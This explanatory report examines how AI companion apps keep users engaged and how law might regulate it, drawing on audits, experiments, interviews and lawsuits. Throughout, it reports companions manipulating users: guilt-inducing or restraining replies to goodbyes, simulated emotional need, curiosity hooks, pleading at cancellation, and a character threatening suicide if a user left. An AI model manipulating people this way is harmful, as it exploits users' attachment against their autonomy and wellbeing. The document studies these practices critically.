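# Regulating engagement-maximising features in AI companions: bans on simulated emotional need, age-gating, monitoring and consumer law

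## How AI companions work and how they make money

An AI companion is a chatbot that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user across many conversations. People treat companions as friends, romantic partners, confidants or fellow players in a story. The business that offers a companion is its operator, and most operators earn more from people who keep coming back. Companions have features that keep users talking, and since 2024 lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have pushed legislators to consider which of these features to restrict, and how.

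Some apps exist only for companionship. Replika gives each user a single companion to shape, while Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer large catalogues of characters. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. General assistants such as ChatGPT are a different product, but people can confide in them too, and they have far more users. *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026), a report from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT's active mobile users at close to a billion in March 2026. If just over 1% of them use it as a companion, that group is larger than Character.AI's entire user base of about 12 million people a month.

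According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children and chatbots, California's statute defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, bots inside video games and stand-alone voice speakers. Because it depends on what the system can do rather than how the operator markets it, a general assistant with a good memory may well fall under it.

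### Where a companion's behaviour comes from

Suppose a user tells their AI companion that they are going to bed. The app generates a new reply rather than looking up a stored one. It combines the persona instructions, some saved facts about the user, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text. It then passes that text to a language model, a program that continues text with statistically likely words, and the continuation becomes the companion's reply.

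A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, including fiction, and then adjusts it to make replies that people rate highly more likely. Persona instructions are written in plain prose and give the character a name, a temperament, a history, a greeting and a few sample exchanges. On Character.AI, any user can write these instructions and publish the character for others. The model itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app saves notes in a database and adds them to the model's input later. This is how a companion can ask a user how an exam went.

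Companion apps add other features to the chat. Replika shows the companion as an animated figure in a furnished room and includes a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away. Linky, a companion app designed like a dating service, sends users many unsolicited messages. An app's pricing determines how much of this users get for free.

| Layer | What the operator controls | What a user who writes a character controls |
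|---|---|---|
| Model training | Choice of model, training data, what counts as a good reply | Very little; on some apps, ratings of replies |
| Persona instructions | House rules for all characters, and the app's own characters | Name, temperament, history, greeting, sample dialogue |
| Stored memory | What the software saves and when it returns to the chat | Facts the writer enters or edits |
| Interface | Avatars, diaries, levels, buttons, cancellation screens | A picture and a profile |
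| Push notifications | Timing, wording, default setting | Nothing for other people's phones |
| Pricing | Free allowance, subscription tiers, currency, advertising | Nothing |

A legal rule has to apply to one or more of these layers, and it can be hard to tell from outside which layer is responsible for a feature. Rauh and colleagues audited five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. One researcher recorded themselves following a fixed script through each app, first as a new user, then exploring it before subscribing, then as a subscriber, and returned after gaps of 4 and 25 hours to check for notifications. Two colleagues then independently coded each recording. They found 171 instances of human-like presentation, such as a character with moods, hunger or a past. Of these, 67 were in the interface designed by the company and 84 came from the model. The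 researchers could not tell how much each had contributed to the remaining 20.

An inspector can check an interface with a screenshot, but a rule about model output needs sampling and some tolerance for error, because output varies between conversations. Either kind of rule is unlikely to work well if it targets the person who wrote the character, who controls only one of the six layers and is often an anonymous hobbyist, possibly a child. California's law puts its duties on the operator, defined as whoever makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. Read literally, that definition might cover someone who publishes a character, but the duties concern what happens on the operator's "companion chatbot platform", which suggests the operator is the company.

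### Subscriptions, in-app currency and advertising

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) argue in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that companies benefit from longer engagement under all the usual ways of charging for companions. That is broadly right, though each way makes a somewhat different user habit profitable.

A subscription, such as the plan Character.AI launched in 2023 at $9.99 a month, costs the same however long the user talks. The operator needs users to renew, and someone who talks to a companion daily and feels attached to it is presumably slower to cancel. In-app currency ties income more closely to what happens in the chat. Users buy coins or gems and spend them on gifts for the character, images or better replies. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited had such a currency. Paying in coins makes it harder for users to see how much real money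 they have spent, and leftover coins give them a reason to return. Replika, Linky and Paradot also give users some currency the first time they open the app each day.

Advertisers pay for exposure, so companion apps that carry advertisements earn more when people use them more. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement each time a user opens a chat. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues studied them, and Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025.

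Character.AI's bankruptcy has made one operator's finances public. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reported on a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. In August 2026 the company took in about $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but it was losing $8–9 million a month. Active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on the platform, although the declaration does not make clear whether that figure dates from before or after the company barred minors from open-ended chat. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

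That comes to roughly 58 cents in computing costs and 44 cents in revenue per month for each of the 12 million monthly users. Longer use is not profitable in itself, because every reply costs the operator money. A devoted user who never subscribes and sees few advertisements is a loss. Operators therefore want attachment that leads to payment, rather than as many minutes of use as possible, and high computing costs give them a reason to limit use and charge for more.

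The industry seems to be getting better at making money from its users. Ma puts companion apps' mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier, and says revenue is growing much faster than user numbers. Digital Today, also using Sensor Tower data, reported that in-app purchases in these apps rose about 30 percent from the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any kind of generative AI app.

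### Dark patterns

Designers and regulators use the term "dark pattern" for a design that steers users towards what benefits the business at the users' expense. The familiar examples are visual, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X", or a hard-to-find cancellation page. Rauh and colleagues use a definition from earlier work on shopping sites and interfaces, which covers any interface that alters the user's choices or the flow of information in ways that benefit the designer and harm the user's welfare, "regardless of designer intent".

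The researchers counted 87 dark patterns in how the five apps presented information, 100 in how the apps presented choices, and 89 that fitted neither group. Linky placed its free daily coins on the subscription screen, so users saw the offers when they collected them. Paradot told users that their companion was forming memories, then showed them an upgrade offer when they tapped to read them. In the third group, the annotators disagreed about 12 percent of the time, twice their average. They were trained and had a written definition, but they could not agree whether a character's message of thanks after a purchase was manipulative or just polite. An enforcement agency would have to decide the same question with money at stake.

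In a companion app, a dark pattern can be a sentence in the chat. De Freitas and colleagues use the term for emotional appeals that arrive just as a user says goodbye, and their experiments tested whether such appeals delay the exit. A December 2025 letter from the attorneys general of more than 40 US states and territories, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, counts "anthropomorphization" itself, meaning human-like presentation, as a dark pattern. That is probably too broad to work as a rule for companions, because users come for their human-like manner and a law that treated it as manipulation would effectively ban the product.

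### Lines that nobody wrote

When a user says they are going to bed, a companion might reply "You're leaving already?", which De Freitas and colleagues give as an example of a guilt-inducing line. An employee may have told the model to delay users who try to leave, but the model can also produce the same words without any such instruction.

One way a companion could learn to plead with users is through training on user approval. The developer collects a signal of success, such as star ratings, a choice between two replies, or whether the user wrote back, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. De Freitas and colleagues note that researchers have traced chatbots' flattery to this kind of training. If the signal is another message from the user, and a hurt-sounding reply to "goodnight" tends to draw one, training will make such replies more likely, even if no engineer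 has ever read them. Character.AI users rate replies from one to four stars, and the ratings mainly affect the character in question but also influence the wider system.

The other route is imitation. Lovers in novels, scripts and fan fiction often beg each other to stay, so a model playing a devoted girlfriend in a parting scene is likely to beg too. Sometimes the user has more or less asked for this. Linky, for example, has a "Yandere" category, named after a stock character in Japanese animation whose love turns possessive and violent.

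De Freitas and colleagues suspect that firms embed these tactics, but a study of what the apps output cannot show whether anyone decided on them, because the reply looks the same either way. If an offence requires intent to manipulate, a prosecutor needs the operator's internal records: the hidden instructions, the training target and the results of tests on retention. If the rule depends on effect, the transcript may be enough. California's AB 2023, as the committee describes it, uses an effect-based rule for interface designs, features and techniques. It would bar an operator from "designing, implementing, or deploying" any that are likely to mislead a reasonable child or impair the child's autonomy.

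Operators can fairly object that this makes them responsible for accidents in a system that produces enormous numbers of replies. The objection is weaker than it would be from a telephone company, because an operator can screen replies before users see them and search its logs for patterns afterwards. But screening is imperfect and adds to computing costs.

### How many people use companions

The most quoted figure on teenagers' use of AI companions comes from a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which Rauh and colleagues cite. In the survey, 72 percent had used a companion at least once, which includes anyone who tried one out of curiosity, and 52 percent were regular users. A third used them for social purposes, which covered "conversation practice, emotional support, role-playing, friendship, or romantic interactions". This last figure is more relevant to the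 debate about emotional attachment, though it still combines romantic use with conversation practice.

Figures for adults are less precise. A June 2025 survey that Rauh and colleagues describe as globally representative found that 70.5 percent of respondents had used AI for emotional support. That figure covers any AI, including ChatGPT, and the high share suggests that many people counted a single request for advice on a bad day. It is therefore weak evidence of how many adults keep up a relationship with a companion.

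*Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reported that state attorneys general cited 2.1 million US accounts on Character.AI whose holders had declared an age under 18. This figure, from company records, counts accounts rather than people, and some of the accounts must be dormant. It also excludes any child who entered an adult's date of birth.

### The cases that brought legislators in

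Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that the platform lacked proper safeguards and used addictive design to increase engagement. In December 2024 two Texas families brought a similar suit. One family alleged that a chatbot had introduced their 17-year-old son to self-harm.

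Adam Raine, 16, had been using ChatGPT, a general assistant. His family sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and persuaded him not to leave signs that his parents might have noticed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts these allegations as fact when explaining why AB 2023 is needed. The case also helps explain why legislators did not confine themselves to apps marketed as companions.

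Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle a lawsuit claiming that addictive design contributed to Sewell Setzer's death, so the claim never reached a verdict. They also agreed to settle related suits, all on undisclosed terms. That month Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI under the state's consumer-protection law and other laws.

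Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", which does not show how much the lawsuits and computing costs each contributed. The platform will probably continue under a new owner. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that a buyer named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has bid more than $32 million to keep it running, with adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories intact. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. A Delaware bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

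## How companions keep users from leaving

Most of the evidence on how companions treat a departing user comes from a working paper by De Freitas and colleagues, which combines an audit of six apps with three experiments. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, because an app can only respond to a departure it can detect. They searched conversations from three sources for 60 parting expressions, from "goodbye" to "ttyl". Users typed at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early general chatbot. The share was about 12% for both Flourish, a mental wellbeing companion, and a GPT-4 companion from an earlier study of loneliness.

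Most users therefore close the app without saying goodbye. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, appearing in more than 50% of the longest ones. Part of that increase may be because the search covered every message, so longer conversations had more chances of a match. Still, it suggests that the people who talk to companions most are also the most likely to say goodbye, and so to see how the companion responds.

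### Six ways to answer a goodbye

In the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user and make small talk with a companion for four exchanges. They then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds, with very high agreement.

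| Tactic | Name in the paper | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesting that it is too soon | Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Plea of need | Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | Emotional pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook | Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
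| Restraint | Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Ignoring user's intent to exit | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes with at least one of these tactics, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish never used any. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Across all 1,200 goodbyes the figure is 31.2%, although the paper's abstract gives 37.4% for the full set. Both averages weight each app equally, regardless of how many users it has.

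These rates apply only when a user says goodbye, and the researchers had no data on how often that happens on the other five apps. If it happens about as often as on Flourish, a rough estimate is that a manipulative farewell appears in 4 or 5% of conversations. The figure would be closer to one in five for very long conversations, where at least half of users say goodbye.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like AI, treats Flourish's rate of zero as a sign that manipulation is a design choice and not an unavoidable feature of companionship. This is right in a narrow sense, since a companion can evidently let 200 people leave politely. But Flourish also differs from the other apps in being a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, having a single supportive persona, and selling no premium extras at the time, and the comparison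 cannot show which of these differences mattered. Business models alone do not easily explain the results, because Chai carried advertising, as PolyBuzz and Talkie did, but had less than a quarter of their rate.

Some of the variation probably comes from the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a jealous boyfriend will presumably protest more than a study partner. The underlying model matters too. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on the same 1,300 companion scenarios, with a second model playing the user and trying to elicit a particular kind of harmful behaviour. The 13 categories of harm include manipulation and control, but also hate speech and self-harm. On average, the safest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed in 4% of conversations and the worst, Qwen3-32B, in 43%. An operator that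 picks a cheap model may therefore get more manipulation without intending to.

Liao and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation. The average failure rate rose from 9.8% when the companion replied once to 28.1% when it replied seven times. In 44% of the failed seven-reply conversations, the first harmful reply came after the third reply. The study was a stress test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often companions fail in ordinary use. But they suggest that an audit of short conversations, like the one by De Freitas and colleagues, could miss behaviour that takes longer to appear.

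### What users do next

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 adults in May 2025. Each participant earned $3 for chatting for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Participants then sent one of three ready-made goodbyes, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit (all except ignoring the goodbye). A prominent "End Conversation" button appeared, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra minutes but did not say so beforehand, so the payment gave participants no reason to stay.

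The last column of the table below comes from a separate experiment in which people read a reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral farewell in that experiment was worded differently.

| Jessie's reply | Mean messages after the goodbye | Mean seconds after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
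| Plea of need | 0.93 | 41.7 | 70.0 |
| Protesting that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 97.8 | 43.0 |

Every tactic delayed people's departure. The paper's most quoted claim, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent after a curiosity hook. At least three-quarters of the people who got a neutral farewell sent nothing more, so the baseline is close to zero and three or four messages produce a large multiple. People who got the hook stayed about six times as long, or 82 seconds longer. A plea of need quadrupled the number of messages, but to less than one per person, and added 26 seconds.

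The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which the participant had answered Jessie at least once more. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite about it. After a reply in which Jessie grabbed the user's arm, one person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Much of the extra engagement after pleas and protests came from people trying to leave without being rude. By contrast, everyone who wrote back after the curiosity hook showed curiosity, with answers like "Sure what is it?"

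Participants then rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel, and the researchers tested whether those feelings explained the delay in leaving. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not for the extra time, which is consistent with people replying angrily and then leaving. Curiosity helped to explain the increase in all three measures after the hook, but had the opposite effect after a plea of need, perhaps because neediness put people off. Guilt did not help to explain any of the measures. The researchers had expected this because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who has had a companion for two years might well feel differently. Enjoyment did not help to explain the delay either. This is the strongest evidence here for calling the tactics manipulative, since an operator could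 otherwise argue that people stay because they are enjoying themselves.

In June 2025 the researchers repeated the curiosity-hook test on a representative US sample of 1,160 people. Half had chatted for 5 minutes beforehand and half for 15. The hook worked again, and chat length made no difference. People who received the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for the rest, while both groups rated their enjoyment at around 57.

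However, curiosity plays a smaller role than the paper's summary suggests. In the second experiment, increased curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds per person, whereas the hook added 82 seconds in the first. The experiments' design may explain some of the gap. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" signals that another message is coming and invites a reply. Neither experiment included a reply that kept the conversation open without withholding anything, such as a question about the user's plans for tomorrow. The experiments therefore show that a hook delays people, but not how much of the delay comes from withholding something and how much from leaving the conversation open.

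### Which tactics users resent

The final experiment was designed to measure the risks manipulative farewells might pose to a company. The 1,137 participants read a short exchange from an invented app, Companiona, rather than chatting themselves. In it, a user said "I'm going to head off now", and the companion gave either one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one, "Okay. That's all for now", which was flatter than Jessie's. Participants then rated whether they would quit the app, whether they would warn others about it, whether the company should be liable for harm and whether it deserved to be sued.

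Participants responded significantly more harshly on all four questions when the companion pleaded need or tried to restrain them. Pressing them for an answer made them more likely to quit and to complain. Protesting that they were leaving too soon raised only the liability rating, and the curiosity hook changed none of the ratings. Even the restraint message averaged only 37 out of 100 on whether the company deserved to be sued, compared with 17 for the neutral farewell. Some participants in the first experiment had reacted more strongly, unprompted, on Reddit. Several called the companion, Jessie, clingy or possessive, and one was reminded of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

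The curiosity hook is the obvious choice for an operator concerned only with retention, because it produced the largest delay and no measurable resentment. A law that forbids only expressions of need would not cover it. Interviewed by Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting that a hook is manipulating them. His own data are less clear-cut, because participants in the final experiment rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They seem to have noticed something but not minded very much.

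Noticing the manipulation may still offer users some protection. People who perceive an intent to manipulate respond less to curiosity, according to the abstract of a talk De Freitas gave in August, published in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's webinar series *The Prompt* (2026). If so, this tactic might stop working once a user has stayed a few times for "one more thing" that proved trivial. None of the experiments could test this, because each participant saw only one farewell.

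The main weakness of the experiments as evidence about real companions is that the participants were paid adults who met a stranger in a single session and said goodbye because the instructions told them to. A plea of need probably has more force from a companion that knows the user's family and troubles, so the experiments may understate the effect of pleas. They may also overstate the effect of hooks. No teenagers took part, although it was their cases that led legislators to get involved. The study remains a working paper, and no journal version or independent replication seems to have appeared. The data and code are public, but the study's ethics rules prevent the researchers from sharing the transcripts, so outsiders cannot recheck how they classified participants' messages to Jessie.

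### Companions that ask for care

People in long relationships with AI companions describe feeling an ongoing obligation to stay more than being tricked when they try to leave. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Six had used a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, rather than an app made for companionship.

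One woman using the app Maoxiang said her companion would ask her "over and over" whether she really loved him or was only there because he met some need of hers. She kept swearing that she loved him. A student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. ChatGPT replied that it was wondering whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked why it was concerned. Both replies are simulated emotional need by the definition used here, but neither user had tried to leave, so an audit that only tests how companions respond to goodbyes would miss them.

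Products appealed to people's urge to care for something before chatbots existed. Karpas traces the tactic to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Many owners grew attached to the creature even though they knew it was not alive. A language model can go further because it can tailor the need it expresses to the user, as the reply to the tired student did.

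Chen and Hiniker also report what they call endless coaxing, in which companions ended nearly every turn with a question and gave departing users a reason to come back. One told a student leaving for school to enjoy the day and said, as a good friend might, that it wanted to hear in the evening "how it all went". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for AI assistants, counts cliffhangers, unfinished threads that give a reason to return, and lines such as "I was waiting for you" as engagement hooks, but makes an exception where the user explicitly asked for a companion. That exception is sensible for an assistant but would excuse nearly everything in companion apps, so regulators have to decide which of these habits users have actually agreed to.

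In the most serious incident in the interviews, a 21-year-old woman tried to end her relationship with a Character.AI character who had criticised her clothes and called her an idiot. The character said that he would kill himself if she left. Another user had written the character and based him on someone in a novel who has a mental illness, so the threat may have been the model staying in role. The woman told the researchers that it scared her even though she knew the character was not real, and that she was afraid to try such a relationship again.

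Another participant had decided to delete Replika after her exams. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. A third participant was visiting her boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent her notifications asking where she was and telling her "I could be better."

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that benefit the product at the user's expense by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that operators design companions to retain users, but their interviews cannot establish this because they show only what the companions wrote, not why. The sample was small and self-selected, some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and all chose which excerpts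 to share. Some were also content, including one who considered the $40 he paid worthwhile for his mental health. The study is good evidence that these behaviours occur on many different systems, but it does not show how often.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat histories of people who had often exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. A message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people in the middle of a romance presumably talk for longer whatever the chatbot says. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) set out a taxonomy for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. It lists the use of emotion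 and intimacy to prolong a chat alongside older problems such as data extraction and coercive charging.

### Rationing the companion

An operator creates artificial scarcity when it limits a companion's time, messages or affection so that it can charge to lift the limit or bring the user back. This can be hard to tell from an ordinary limit, since computing costs give the operator an honest reason to cap free messages and images. It can help to ask whether lifting the limit would cost the operator anything. An affectionate reply costs no more to generate than a cool one, so if a user has to earn or buy affection, the operator has created the shortage.

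Rauh and colleagues walked through five companion apps and recorded three groups of dark patterns, which add up to 276 instances: 63 in Replika, 59 in Linky, 53 in HiWaifu, 51 in Paradot and 50 in Nomi. The totals are surprisingly close for such different products, but they don't measure severity, and an app with more screens has more places where dark patterns can appear. The main theme they found was making money, and 35 of the instances were on subscription pages or in the apps' own advertisements for subscriptions.

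All five apps disclosed that a feature cost money only after the user had taken steps to use it. HiWaifu listed features as free and put the limits in the small print, and both HiWaifu and Nomi displayed subscriber-only features as if they were available. The researchers also found a default setting that used a paid chat model even though there were free ones. By the time users see the price, they have already decided they want the feature, which may be a picture from a companion they are fond of.

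Linky, Paradot and Replika each score the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the score, which Paradot counts in "relationship points", and higher levels unlock features, including greater "intimacy" with the character. The operator decides which actions earn points, so it can reward whatever habits suit the business, though it could say that levels imitate the way human relationships deepen with time. The walk-through was too short to reach the higher levels, so it does not show how much time or money full intimacy takes.

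In-app currency links these limits to one another and to users' spending. Users can buy coins or earn them by doing things the operator wants. Linky and Paradot give coins to users who switch on notifications, and Paradot and HiWaifu give them to users who invite friends. Linky also lets users gamble coins on randomly drawn cards. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps used some form of "playing by appointment", a term from video game research for designs that make people return on the game's schedule. Where there was no daily reward, the app sent notifications or the character expressed worry about the user's absence. Scarcity and simulated need can thus both bring users back, and an operator that can no longer use one can rely on the other.

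Some companion apps also promise a better partner to users who pay. Paradot advertised a companion that would be "smarter, more emotionally aware" after an upgrade. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts warmly when the user buys something for it. This differs from a shop assistant smiling at a sale because users may believe that the companion loves them.

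The clearest case of a companion app combining emotional pressure with scarcity comes from one of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 23-year-old woman who used BIMOBIMO. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When she and her companion argued, he would angrily block her, and she had to send message after message to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast", she said, and after that she had to pay. There is no evidence that the company planned the quarrels. A model can pick up sulking from fiction, and the cap may exist to control costs. But the combination is still profitable, and the operator could discover this by checking which conversations come just before a purchase.

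Older dark patterns reappear when users try to cancel. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu did not clearly explain how to unsubscribe. They also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's also asked why they were cancelling. HiWaifu's gave a mildly guilt-inducing reply and then described itself walking away, while Paradot's sent a picture of a blank face and no text. These were single replies, and another attempt might have produced different ones.

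## What heavy use does to users, and who is most at risk

Someone who talks to a companion for longer may be having a pleasant evening or neglecting their friends, and usage time alone does not show which. Legislators need evidence that a design harms people to justify restricting it. The debate often conflates three claims that have different levels of support. There is good evidence that heavy users are lonelier, but conflicting evidence on whether using companions makes people lonelier. The third claim is that particular design features make things worse. There is fairly good evidence that a warmer, more human-like manner makes people more attached, though not that it makes them lonelier.

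### Heavy users are lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. The trial was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Participants used the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4, time with other people on a scale of 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot on a scale of 1 to 5.

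Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, 0.10 for dependence and −0.05 for socialising. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain the slight falls in average loneliness and socialising over the four weeks.

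Participants in this trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. That person would be a light user of a companion app such as Character.AI, where the reported average is about 120 minutes a day.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied actual companion users over a much longer period. They surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported lower wellbeing and spending less time with other people. Heavier use in the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, but it did predict heavier use in the second survey, which was associated with lower wellbeing at that time.

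The claim in the paper's subtitle, that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, is stronger than this design can support. Someone who lost a friend or a job during the year might have become unhappy first and then turned to the app. The indirect link was also small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Heavy users were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

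### Whether use causes loneliness

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is the best attempt to separate cause from effect in ordinary use. It followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, surveying them four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness when the researchers measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

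Both could be true. Lonely people may turn to chatbots and then become a little lonelier. But the result is fragile because it depends on which questionnaire the researchers use, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

Experiments avoid reverse causation, and on the whole they have not found that companions make people lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on participants' relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, but it is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

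Some experiments found a benefit. De Freitas, who led the farewell experiments, also led *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), written with Uguralp and colleagues. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a companion, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 out of 100 in the companion group and from 38.4 to 31.3 in the group that talked to a person. It did not change significantly with YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The comparison with human company is limited because the "person" was a stranger doing the same paid online task, and the companion and person groups had only about 50 people each.

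The researchers then ran a week-long version. Of those who completed it, 314 chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 only answered questions about loneliness. A session lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, but over the week loneliness fell at about the same rate in both groups. The companion seems to have given people some relief each day, but there was no clear sign that the relief accumulated.

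A further experiment with 1,381 people helps explain why companions relieve loneliness. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for an unemotional assistant running on the same model. The difference came mostly from whether people felt heard. This is a serious argument against restricting human-like behaviour in general, because the warmth that worries legislators also reduces loneliness. It does much less to justify letting companions plead with users who want to leave, since a companion can make people feel heard without pleading.

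### What design adds

The strongest evidence on design comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To vary only how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship, they found a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to relationship-seeking and added more or less of it as the model wrote. This produced five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to extremely warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and disclosed more about themselves over time.

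The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, which they talked to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people who had the warm versions with those who had the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference with a warm chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
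| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the chatbot for problems and advice | +2.7 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

Warmth therefore made people more attached without making them measurably better or worse off. The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial ruled out all but very small average effects over a month of light use. It could not show the effects of using a companion for a year, or for two hours a day.

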